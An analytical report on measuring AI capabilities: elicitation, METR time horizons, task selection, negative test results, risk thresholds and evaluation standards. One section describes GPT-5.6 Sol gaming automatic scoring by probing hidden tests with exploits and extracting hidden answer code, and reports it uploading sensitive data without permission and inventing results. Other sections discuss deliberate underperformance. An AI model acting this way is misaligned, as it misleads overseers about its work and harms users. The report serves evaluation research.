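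Rewording helps only the second model. If each of its answers has an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority answer from three wordings will be right 78% of the time. The first model will miss the same five spatial questions however the evaluator phrases them, so only tools, further training or some other form of elicitation might help it.

Unstable answers can also make an even profile look spiky. If the second model takes the test in only one wording, and each answer again has an independent 70% chance of being right, its scores in the two subjects will differ by at least 20 percentage points about 46% of the time. Evaluators can reduce this error by asking more questions and averaging over several wordings before comparing subjects.

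Users may still see a different profile from the one evaluators measure. Morris and colleagues point out that people vary in how well they write prompts, so some won't get the performance measured on a benchmark. A weakness that users complain about may therefore be an elicitation gap, which evaluators can check by running the users' prompts alongside better ones.

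## What time horizons and test suites leave out

When a model is much better at some kinds of task than at others, its overall score and its time horizon both depend on how many tasks of each kind the test contains.

### One horizon for two kinds of task

Suppose a model's chance of completing a task that takes a skilled human t hours is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + t/h),

which is METR's curve with β = 1. Let h, the 50% horizon, be 160 hours on verifiable tasks and 1.6 hours on all others. In a suite with equal numbers of each, the model succeeds on 91% of the verifiable 16-hour tasks and 9% of the other 16-hour tasks, or 50% overall. The suite therefore gives the model a 50% horizon of 16 hours, which is ten times too short for verifiable tasks and ten times too long for the rest.

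The table shows the same model's horizons in three suites. In the last column, its horizon on verifiable tasks has doubled to 320 hours and nothing else has changed.

| Share of verifiable tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon after the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.62 hours | 32 minutes | 2.64 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours | 62 minutes | 22.6 hours |
| 80% | 98 hours | 7.4 hours | 194 hours |

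On either kind of task alone, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. In the suite split evenly between the two, it is about a fifteenth, because the model must succeed on at least 60% of the tasks it is worse at to reach 80% overall.

The apparent pace of progress also depends on the share of verifiable tasks in the suite. The same improvement nearly doubles the 50% horizon in the suite with 80% verifiable tasks, but raises it by less than 1% in the suite with 20%.

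Changes to a real test suite can also shift time horizons substantially. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR changed its testing software at the same time, so the new tasks may not account for all of these shifts.

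### Why suites favour tasks that a computer can score

With 228 tasks and eight attempts at each, evaluators have 1,824 results to score for every model. If one person spent half an hour judging each result, scoring a single model would take about 23 working weeks. Evaluators therefore mostly choose tasks that a computer can score.

Tasks that can be scored automatically also tend to be ones that developers can train models on with automatic rewards, and some let an agent check its own work as it goes. A suite chosen for automatic scoring will therefore contain a larger share of the tasks models do best than ordinary work does.

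METR's 2025 paper on time horizons acknowledges systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, in a list that Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. The first is automatic scoring, which requires solutions in a format the scorer can read and so leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. None of the tasks involve working with or against other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or carry a heavy penalty for mistakes. An agent that breaks a test program can usually repair it, but some mistakes in real work can't be undone, such as emailing the wrong contract to a customer.

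Witkin concludes that METR's benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace much of human knowledge work. That goes too far if it means the measurements are uninformative about software, since a model that can repair a program in a test can probably repair many programs outside one. His criticism is stronger against applying the same horizon to jobs the suite doesn't cover. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that in many workplaces it isn't clear what needs doing, the goal changes as people work, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

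Developers' training priorities can widen the difference. *How to game the METR plot*, an online post about METR's older suite, notes that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, and that most of these involved cybersecurity or machine-learning engineering. OpenAI had openly targeted both skills in its coding models. The post argues that the chart measures what developers were already working on, so its trend may not carry over to other work. It doesn't claim that they trained models to improve their position on the chart.

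Poor elicitation and task selection cause different errors, and both can affect the same result. Suppose a tight token budget makes the model in the table appear to have a horizon of 60 hours on verifiable tasks, when its true horizon is 160 hours. In a suite with 80% verifiable tasks, its measured overall horizon would be about 38 hours. That figure understates the model's horizon on verifiable tasks but greatly overstates its horizon on other tasks.

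A suite also needs tasks that the best models fail, because otherwise it can't show the limits of their ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite. Lee reports that METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but with an interval this wide, much of the increase could have been noise.

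### GPT-5.6 Sol and the hidden tests

Automatic scoring can also let a model score well without doing the work. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software suite and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

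The model's time horizon depends mostly on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement.

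Counting an attempt that used a shortcut as a failure is correct if the question is whether the model did the task as instructed. But it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting the attempt as a success treats finding the answer as equal to producing it. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model.

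A time horizon is especially vulnerable to cheating because it rests on the assumption that longer tasks are harder. Stealing the answer to a 100-hour task may be no harder than stealing the answer to a one-hour task. Suppose exploits succeed on a share c of tasks of every length, and the model's results on the remaining tasks follow the curve in the earlier example with horizon h. If evaluators count the exploits as successes, the measured horizon becomes

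h / (1 − 2c).

With c = 0.30, the measured horizon is 2.5 times too long, and with c = 0.45 it is ten times too long. A horizon of 11.3 hours without cheating would become about 280 hours with c = 0.48. Once c reaches 0.5, the model succeeds at least half the time at every task length, so it has no finite horizon. These shares are invented, but they show that a modest increase in successful cheating can greatly lengthen the measured horizon.

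METR can only correct for the cheating it detects. It also believes that the wording of the instructions and scaffold prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Two evaluators using different prompts might therefore measure different time horizons for equally capable models.

METR used other evidence to judge GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities. Based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI, it concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones in software and research and couldn't fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and that none of METR's conclusions changed because of it.

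Cheating in a test may be much more common than similar behaviour in ordinary use. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports OpenAI's estimate that in about one in 400 real coding tasks given by its employees, the model did something that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. That category includes uploading sensitive data without permission as well as inventing research results, so the estimate can't be compared directly with METR's cheating rate. But it is another reason not to assume that a model will treat a customer's request the same way as a scored test.

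### Tests that require judgement

METR has since added harder tasks and some that a program can't score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports METR's results for public models on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks than the original suite and more open-ended ones.

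*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The account is second-hand, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. In one, they designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

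Designing an evaluation is a good test of research judgement because a design can be complete and clearly written but measure nothing researchers need to know. A program could check that the evaluation runs, but could not easily check whether it is worth running. Still, a result of zero useful designs is hard to interpret without knowing how often METR's staff find one another's proposals useful. Counting only useful designs can also hide gradual progress, as in the debate experiment.

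Human review can also add to an automatically measured result. The Decoder reports that METR had six AI models work on the NanoGPT speedrun, the model-training contest, starting from an already highly optimised version with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR checked them carefully. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

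The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original. A timer measures only how much faster training became, so it doesn't distinguish a new idea that others can build on from another small adjustment. A research group would value the two very differently.

Training speed is easy to measure, so a lack of automatic feedback can't explain the small gains. They resemble the results of Ryan Greenblatt's AI research task, where agents had trouble finding good ideas. People find this difficult too. Two of the most active contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

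### Work inside OpenAI and Google

Companies' records of their own AI use avoid part of the selection problem, because they cover tasks staff needed done rather than tasks evaluators chose for a test. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) compared such records with forecasts based on benchmarks. OpenAI had published success rates for internal tasks of different lengths in September and updated them in November, while Google DeepMind had published a similar chart for a single period.

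Naam reads the 80% horizon as about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He says estimates based on capability indexes and METR's data were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. This implies estimates of roughly six and nine hours.

A difference this large is strong evidence that benchmark horizons don't transfer directly to everyday research, but several things could make it exaggerate the difference in ability. One is how people measure a task's length. METR times generally skilled people, while an expert in the particular area may finish much faster, up to ten times faster by Naam's estimate. If this accounted for a full factor of ten, the remaining gaps would be factors of about four and three.

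The benchmark figures that Naam compares with companies' records are also estimates. He projects them from other tests, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They are not METR's direct measurements of the same models.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and a curve with β = 1 has an 80% horizon of 2.5 hours. If 15% of its tasks are impossible because of missing information or broken tools, its 80% horizon falls to about 38 minutes. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon. Naam's figure of 16 minutes is longer than OpenAI's own because he tried to correct for ambiguous tasks, unsolvable tasks and tool errors. He finds that the uncertainty in this correction doesn't change his conclusions much.

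The mix of tasks could explain much of what remains. In the earlier table, the same model's 80% horizon is 7.4 hours when verifiable tasks make up 80% of the suite and 32 minutes when they make up 20%, a 14-fold difference. A model could easily have a short horizon in a workplace with many poorly defined tasks even if it can do weeks of well-defined work.

Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. One possible explanation is that the model improved mainly on verifiable tasks. Another is that employees gave better models harder work, in which case a newer model could be more capable but succeed no more often on two-hour tasks. A company could test these explanations by running old and new models on the same sample of internal tasks and having the staff who requested the work judge the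 results without knowing which model produced them.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most important evidence that progress on tests has practical consequences comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3, according to long extracts on the blog thezvi.

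Part of the estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three unreleased models that Anthropic had trained between July and October. A chart of only its public models would therefore show less of the acceleration.

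METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considered that figure very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that extra hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted so long. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves.) Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. This may be compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without speeding up the growth of its training compute.

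Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning properly because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR's team also had some internal disagreements, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

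There are still reasons to take the conclusion seriously. METR had far more access than any outside critic, accepts no payment for its evaluations, and was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but added that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The redactions weaken the 80% attribution more than the estimate of 1.9, because the attribution depends more on internal evidence that readers can't see.

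According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate real improvement. Growth may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make later growth look faster. However, automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

Naam's and METR's findings are therefore compatible. A company can double its rate of progress on well-specified tasks while its models remain unreliable at much of its everyday work. In METR's account, AI contributed mostly by assisting Anthropic's researchers rather than working alone, so people could supply the judgement the models lacked.

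### How much narrow strength can change

An AI that is strong only on verifiable tasks can speed up a larger project, but the parts it can't help with limit the gain. If those tasks make up a share s of the working time and the AI makes them k times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

If half of a project's work becomes ten times faster, the whole project becomes about 1.8 times faster. Even if that half took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. If 90% of the work became ten times faster, the project would be about 5.3 times faster.

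This helps explain how very large gains for individuals can produce a much smaller gain for their company. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using its best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. If that were true of 55% of the company's research work and the rest didn't speed up, research would go about twice as fast. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence because they came largely from informal polls that people answered with little effort, so the match with its own estimate may be a coincidence.

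AI can therefore speed up progress before a developer has automated all of its research. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, one of its criticisms was that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

The formula assumes that the work AI can't do stays the same, but verification that is fast and takes little compute can also reduce the need for judgement. A researcher with time to test only one of ten ideas has to choose well, but that matters much less if agents can test all ten overnight. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so agents that tested such ideas for them could save them a lot of work. Agents help less when each test needs a full-scale training run.

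Skill at a narrow task can also matter a great deal when the task is valuable or dangerous in itself. Models have already completed The Last Ones, the simulated network attack. A model that can carry out such an attack on a real company could cause serious harm even if it is bad at choosing research questions, and an attacker can tell whether a break-in has worked. In mathematics, a proof that passes a reliable proof checker is correct even if the model that wrote it is bad at legal writing.

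In many other jobs, tasks a computer can check are a small part of the work. When Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in March 2025, METR noted that the best agents still couldn't reliably do relatively low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. Models have improved greatly since then, but an assistant still has to interpret vague requests and decide whose meeting matters more. If an assistant spent 20% of their time on tasks a computer can check, an AI that did all of those tasks instantly would make the job at most 1.25 times faster.

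## When a failed test shows that a model cannot do something

A model can fail a test for many reasons, but developers and governments still have to act on failures. For example, if a model fails every attempt at a simulated network attack, its developer may release it with weaker safeguards than a success would have required.

To get from "the model failed under strong elicitation" to "the model can't do this", an evaluator needs five premises:

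1. The evaluators elicited the model at least as well as its users could.
2. The tasks let the model use the abilities in which it is strong.
3. More attempts or a larger budget would not have changed the result.
4. The model was trying.
5. No later improvement will change the result while people still rely on it.

How much a failure shows depends on how likely an able model would have been to pass. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model can do the task, and let d be the chance that a model with the ability passes. A model without the ability always fails. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is

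π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π).

Suppose the evaluators start with π = 0.5. If d is 0.95, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the capability to about 5%. If elicitation is poor and d is only 0.3, a failure lowers it to 41%, so the evaluators learn very little. Small doubts also add up. Suppose each of the first four premises has an independent 90% chance of being true, and an able model passes only when all four are true. Then d is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the probability after a failure is still 26%.

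Nobody knows d for a real test, although experiments with password-locked models give some idea of it.

### Testers as stand-ins for users

In Redwood Research's account of elicitation against misuse, a team of testers stands in for the people who might misuse the model. This works if the testers are at least as capable as those people. In Redwood's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for terrorists acting alone. The contractors probably outnumber all such attackers combined, and each is probably more skilled.

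Testers keep their advantage over a lone attacker even though a popular model has a huge number of users and only one of them has to find a better prompt. Redwood Research concedes that no team of testers is more competent than the whole open-source community, but neither is a lone attacker. When the community publishes a better scaffold or training method, the testers can use it too.

This reply depends on who the attacker is. AISI points out that people differ widely in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and the computing they can afford. A test may give good evidence about what a lone novice could do with a model but little about what a well-funded group could do. Evaluators therefore have to say which users they are trying to match.

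### Tasks that allow the model's own methods

Models often work differently from people. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that Redwood Research cites, agents ran the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants. Limiting the agents to the number of scoring runs that people need would have ruled out their usual strategy. A failure would then have shown only that the agents couldn't do the task the way people do it.

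Evaluators can reduce this problem by letting the agent choose its own method and giving it the tools a real user would have. They can also use tasks that are easier than the real ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that its simulated networks have no active defenders and that the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't tell whether a model that succeeds there could attack a well-defended system. A failure is more informative, because a model that can't get through an undefended network is unlikely to get through the same network with defenders.

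A task must be easier than the real one in every way that matters before failure on it supports the conclusion that a model cannot do the real one. For example, a simulated attack may contain an obstacle that a real attacker could go around, and the model may have failed only because of that obstacle.

### How many failures are enough

If a model's score is still rising at the largest compute budget tested, that is a clear sign that more compute could change the result. When every attempt fails, the score stays at zero across all budgets, and evaluators have to ask how often the model might succeed with more attempts.

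If all n independent attempts fail, evaluators can be 95% confident only that the chance of success per attempt is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten attempts this limit is 26%, and for 100 attempts it is 3%. At a 3% success rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, if evaluators make only as many attempts as the attacker will, failing every time can't rule out that the attacker will probably succeed. To be 95% confident that an attacker with ten attempts has less than a 5% chance of success, evaluators would need about 580 failures in a row.

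Few evaluators could run 580 attempts at a long task, but partial progress can provide evidence from fewer attempts. A model might fail a 32-step task in all ten attempts. If it never got past the third step, an eleventh attempt is very unlikely to succeed. If it reached step 31 twice, it may be close to succeeding.

### What prompting and fine-tuning each assume

A model can fail a task because it wasn't trying, or was trying to do something else. Redwood Research examines what evaluators have to assume about what the model is trying to do when they use each of the two main elicitation methods.

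If developers prompt a helpful-only model, they have to know the plausible reasons why it might do worse than it could, and assume that the helpful-only training removed most of these causes and that the rest are unlikely. An aversion to harmful tasks is fairly easy to address. It would show up in training as well as in the test, so developers can probably remove it by including some dangerous tasks in the training.

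Imitation of people is harder to deal with. Suppose evaluators ask a model to write something that will fool a detector of harmful behaviour. The model might write what a person would write if asked, without working out what would fool the detector. General helpfulness training may not correct this, because the model's answer already looks helpful.

Fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself can correct such habits, but only if whatever holds the model back in the test also holds it back on the training tasks. If evaluators have ten dangerous tasks and use five for training and five for testing, a problem that affects only one of the test tasks will never come up in training.

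The training must also reward better performance. Training on demonstrations weaker than the model's own best work can leave much of its ability hidden, as training on Llama-7B's answers did in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments. Training on human ratings fails similarly if the raters can't recognise the better answer. Finally, the training has to work with the available data, which may be limited because expert demonstrations are expensive.

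Prompting relies on general training carrying over to the dangerous task, while fine-tuning relies on good training data for that task. Because these assumptions can fail for different reasons, failure under both methods is better evidence that a model cannot do the task than failure under either alone. A model might also underperform deliberately, and neither method is certain to prevent that.

Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question" and recommends testing it on models such as password-locked ones. These experiments are limited because researchers can only hide an ability they have already observed.

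### Mythos Preview and the industrial-control test

Two tests that AISI ran about a month apart show how several of these premises can fail at once. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated attack called Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

AISI reported that the model had got stuck on the ordinary computing sections, and warned that the failure didn't necessarily show a weakness in attacks on operational technology, meaning the systems that run physical machinery. The model had to get through the office network before it could attack the control system, so getting stuck earlier left that ability untested. The failure also didn't mark a plateau, because performance on AISI's simulated attacks was still rising at the limit of 100 million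 tokens.

In May, AISI reported that a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. AISI concluded that abilities can jump noticeably without a new model release.

It is hard to know how much of the change was improvement. If the April version also had ten attempts, as it did on The Last Ones, chance could explain a good part of the change. A model with a 15% chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten about 20% of the time and succeed at least three times about 18% of the time. On The Last Ones, the newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the April version. That supports a real improvement, but ten attempts each is still a small sample.

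A report on such results has to identify which checkpoint was tested. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some sceptics argued that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 matched the April checkpoint of Mythos Preview but succeeded only half as often as the newer checkpoint, so the sceptics' comparison depends on which checkpoint they mean.

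A negative result can be useful even if it might be overturned within a month. Redwood Research suggests treating a model's deployment as a series of short periods in which its surroundings hardly change. The developer runs the tests for one period, then repeats them as scaffolds and training methods improve, so the claim that a model can't do something only has to hold until the next test.

This works as long as the model stays on the developer's own servers, where the developer can restrict access after a worrying result. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't take them back. A negative result would then have to hold through every improvement anyone later makes to the model, which is far more than a single round of testing can establish.

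### One weak step and a risk threshold

Developers typically set thresholds in their safety frameworks, promising a certain level of protection if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. These thresholds are easiest to apply when a model is about equally good at every part of a dangerous task. When its capabilities are uneven, a single number can be badly misleading.

Suppose an attack has five independent steps, and a model succeeds at them with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Its chance of completing all five is the product, about 8%. The table shows how that chance changes under different conditions.

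| Condition | Chance of completing all five steps |
|---|---|
| The model works alone | 8% |
| The model becomes perfect at the first four steps | 10% |
| The model can try the last step ten times and recognise success | 50% |
| A person raises the last step to 0.8 | 61% |

The model's average success rate per step is 77%. It would count as very capable under a threshold based on that average, but as nearly harmless under one based on whether it can complete the attack alone. Neither measure predicts what someone good at the last step could do with the model.

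The trend is just as hard to interpret. If several releases in a row improve only the first four steps, the chance of completing the attack can't rise above 10%, and the danger seems to have stopped growing. If a later release improves only the last step, from 0.1 to 0.8, the chance jumps from about 8% to 61%. A developer who considered 8% comfortably below a 50% threshold would have had no warning from the overall score.

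But the weak step may be a barrier for many people. Somebody who could raise its chance of success only to 0.15 would bring the overall chance to 11%. If the last step takes years of laboratory experience, few attackers can supply it. The same model could therefore pose a serious risk with an expert user but a minor one with a novice, so a threshold needs to specify the user as well as the task. It also helps to test each step separately, with the earlier steps already completed. Such a test would have shown whether the April version of Mythos Preview could attack the control system itself.

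In a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in 2026, people without laboratory experience attempted biology laboratory work with help from either mid-2025 AI models or the internet alone. The success rate was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% with the internet alone.

This design has an important strength that most safety tests lack. The participants were novices, so nobody had to assume that professional testers were a fair substitute for them. The trial is therefore good evidence that those models didn't give novices a large advantage in completing the work.

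It is much weaker evidence that the models were no help at all. With success rates this low, the result depends on a few people. In groups of 76, for example, 5.2% and 6.6% would be about four and five people. One difficult step could also hide progress on the others. Suppose the work had five steps, and AI raised a novice's success rate on each of four steps from 80% to 95% but left the fifth at 10%. The chance of finishing would rise from 4% to 8%, or from about three people in 76 to about six, which a trial of that size could easily miss. Success rates for each step would be more informative.

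The result also can't settle the question for models released since, or for people who already have laboratory skills and need help with something else. Both cases would need new trials.

### Outdated models in academic papers

Many published claims about what AI can't do don't give readers enough information to check their premises. Gringras and Salahshoor audited this literature in *Frontier Lag* (posted in May 2026, revised in September). They started with 112,303 records from the OpenAlex catalogue, dated January 2022 to April 2026, and used a language model to pick out 18,574 papers that evaluate named language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, programming and education.

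For 12,668 of these papers, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the strongest model tested with the best one publicly available at the time. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year, and GPT-4o was still the model that papers relied on most often in the first quarter of 2026.

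The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't report when their tests took place. Only 18.4% of those with readable full text gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap is 14.84 points if they assume no delay and 3.83 if they assume a year. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, it was 3.52. Those papers aren't a random sample, but the estimate of 10.45 points may well be too high. The gap remained positive under every assumption they tried.

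Papers reported even less about elicitation. Among those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% of full texts reported whether that mode was on, but only 2.2% of abstracts did. Among those that tested a model able to use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model was given any. Yet an estimated 52.5% of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested.

Gringras and Salahshoor also counted papers with three faults at once: use of a model at least 12 points behind the frontier, weak or unreported elicitation, and a general conclusion without any comparison with people. In the fields where they expected a comparison with people, 790 of 8,921 papers (8.9%) had all three faults.

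They give an invented example of how this can mislead. A clinical study tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search, and its abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract could reasonably assume this applies to today's systems. By the formula at the start of this section, this failure hardly lowers the probability that a current model with good elicitation could make the diagnosis.

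To suggest how far weak elicitation could lower a score, the audit applies nine downgrades to a result of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, reducing it to 9.9%. The calculation is only an illustration and can't isolate the effect of elicitation, because six of the steps are estimates and the other three also replace the model with an older one.

The audit doesn't show that negative findings are wrong, because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the studies with newer models. They expected papers with negative conclusions to use models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, but found no such difference (estimate −0.29 points, 95% confidence interval −0.79 to 0.20). Outdated models are a problem throughout this literature, including in papers that report successes.

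### What the EU code and developers' frameworks require

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects people to use it. Examples of such methods include extra computation during the test, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts.

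The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, as CSET notes, but companies can use it to comply with the binding duties of the EU's AI Act. The code allows less advanced evaluation methods if they conclusively rule out a risk. This exception makes sense for a model that is plainly too weak to be dangerous. For a stronger model it is close to circular, because a simple test rules out a risk conclusively only if better elicitation wouldn't have changed the result.

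According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must get adequate access, including to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safety restrictions. An evaluator who can test only the public version may mistake a refusal for an inability.

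Developers' own frameworks vary much more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether the framework justifies the claim that its elicitation methods are thorough enough to match those of realistic attackers. On this criterion, OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five companies zero.

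The frameworks also differed on when to test again. Anthropic's framework set intervals in both time and compute. Naver's called for a new evaluation every three months or whenever performance had risen sixfold. Microsoft's called for one at least every six months, to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this point. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

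These scores involve some judgement, and they measure what companies had put in writing by 2025, not what the companies do. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, so its scores may no longer apply.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation in actual tests of their leading models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their methods, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba didn't mention any. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts per cybersecurity task. OpenAI reported 12 attempts on some cyber tests and also used further training and scaffolds, but didn't specify which evaluations used them. Readers therefore couldn't tell how strong the elicitation was when a model failed a particular test, even though OpenAI's framework scored highest on elicitation.

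California has made such frameworks partly enforceable. Stelling and colleagues explain that its law SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. A company can therefore be fined for not doing the elicitation it promised, but there is little to enforce if its framework promises nothing specific.

METR (2025) has published framework text matched to the EU code that combines state-of-the-art elicitation, set trigger points for new evaluations, and safety margins. A margin helps guard against small errors in a score. But in the five-step example, a margin in the overall success rate would look wide until the last step improved, so developers would also need to watch the weakest step.

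### What an evaluation report must state

Two recent proposals cover much of the basic information. Gringras and Salahshoor offer VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for describing the system that researchers tested. Its three core items are the exact model version, the kind of capability the paper makes claims about, and whether the model used reasoning. They estimate that most papers could report these in about two sentences. Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Eval Factsheets*, provide a 27-item questionnaire about the test itself, including who made it, what it measures, where its data come from, how it judges answers and what could make it unreliable.

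A reader who wants to know whether a failure shows inability needs some further details. At a minimum, a report should state:

- the exact version or checkpoint of the model, the date of the test, and whether the model had training to refuse such tasks
- the prompts, scaffold, tools, reasoning setting and any fine-tuning, along with the kind of user that the testers were trying to match and how much time they spent
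- how the task differs from the real activity, which steps the model completed and which it never reached
- the number of attempts, the budget for each, the highest success rate that the failures leave possible, and whether performance was still rising
- how often the model failed because of a refusal, a broken tool or an early submission, and how often because of a mistake in the work itself
- how long the developer intends to rely on the result, and what change would lead to a new test.

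Because some of these details could help an attacker or reveal a company's secrets, a developer can give the full record to an independent evaluator and publish a shorter statement. For the first Cooling Tower result, the developer could state that the April checkpoint of Mythos Preview didn't get past the ordinary computing sections with up to 100 million tokens per attempt and no defenders on the network, and that its ability to attack the control system remains unknown.
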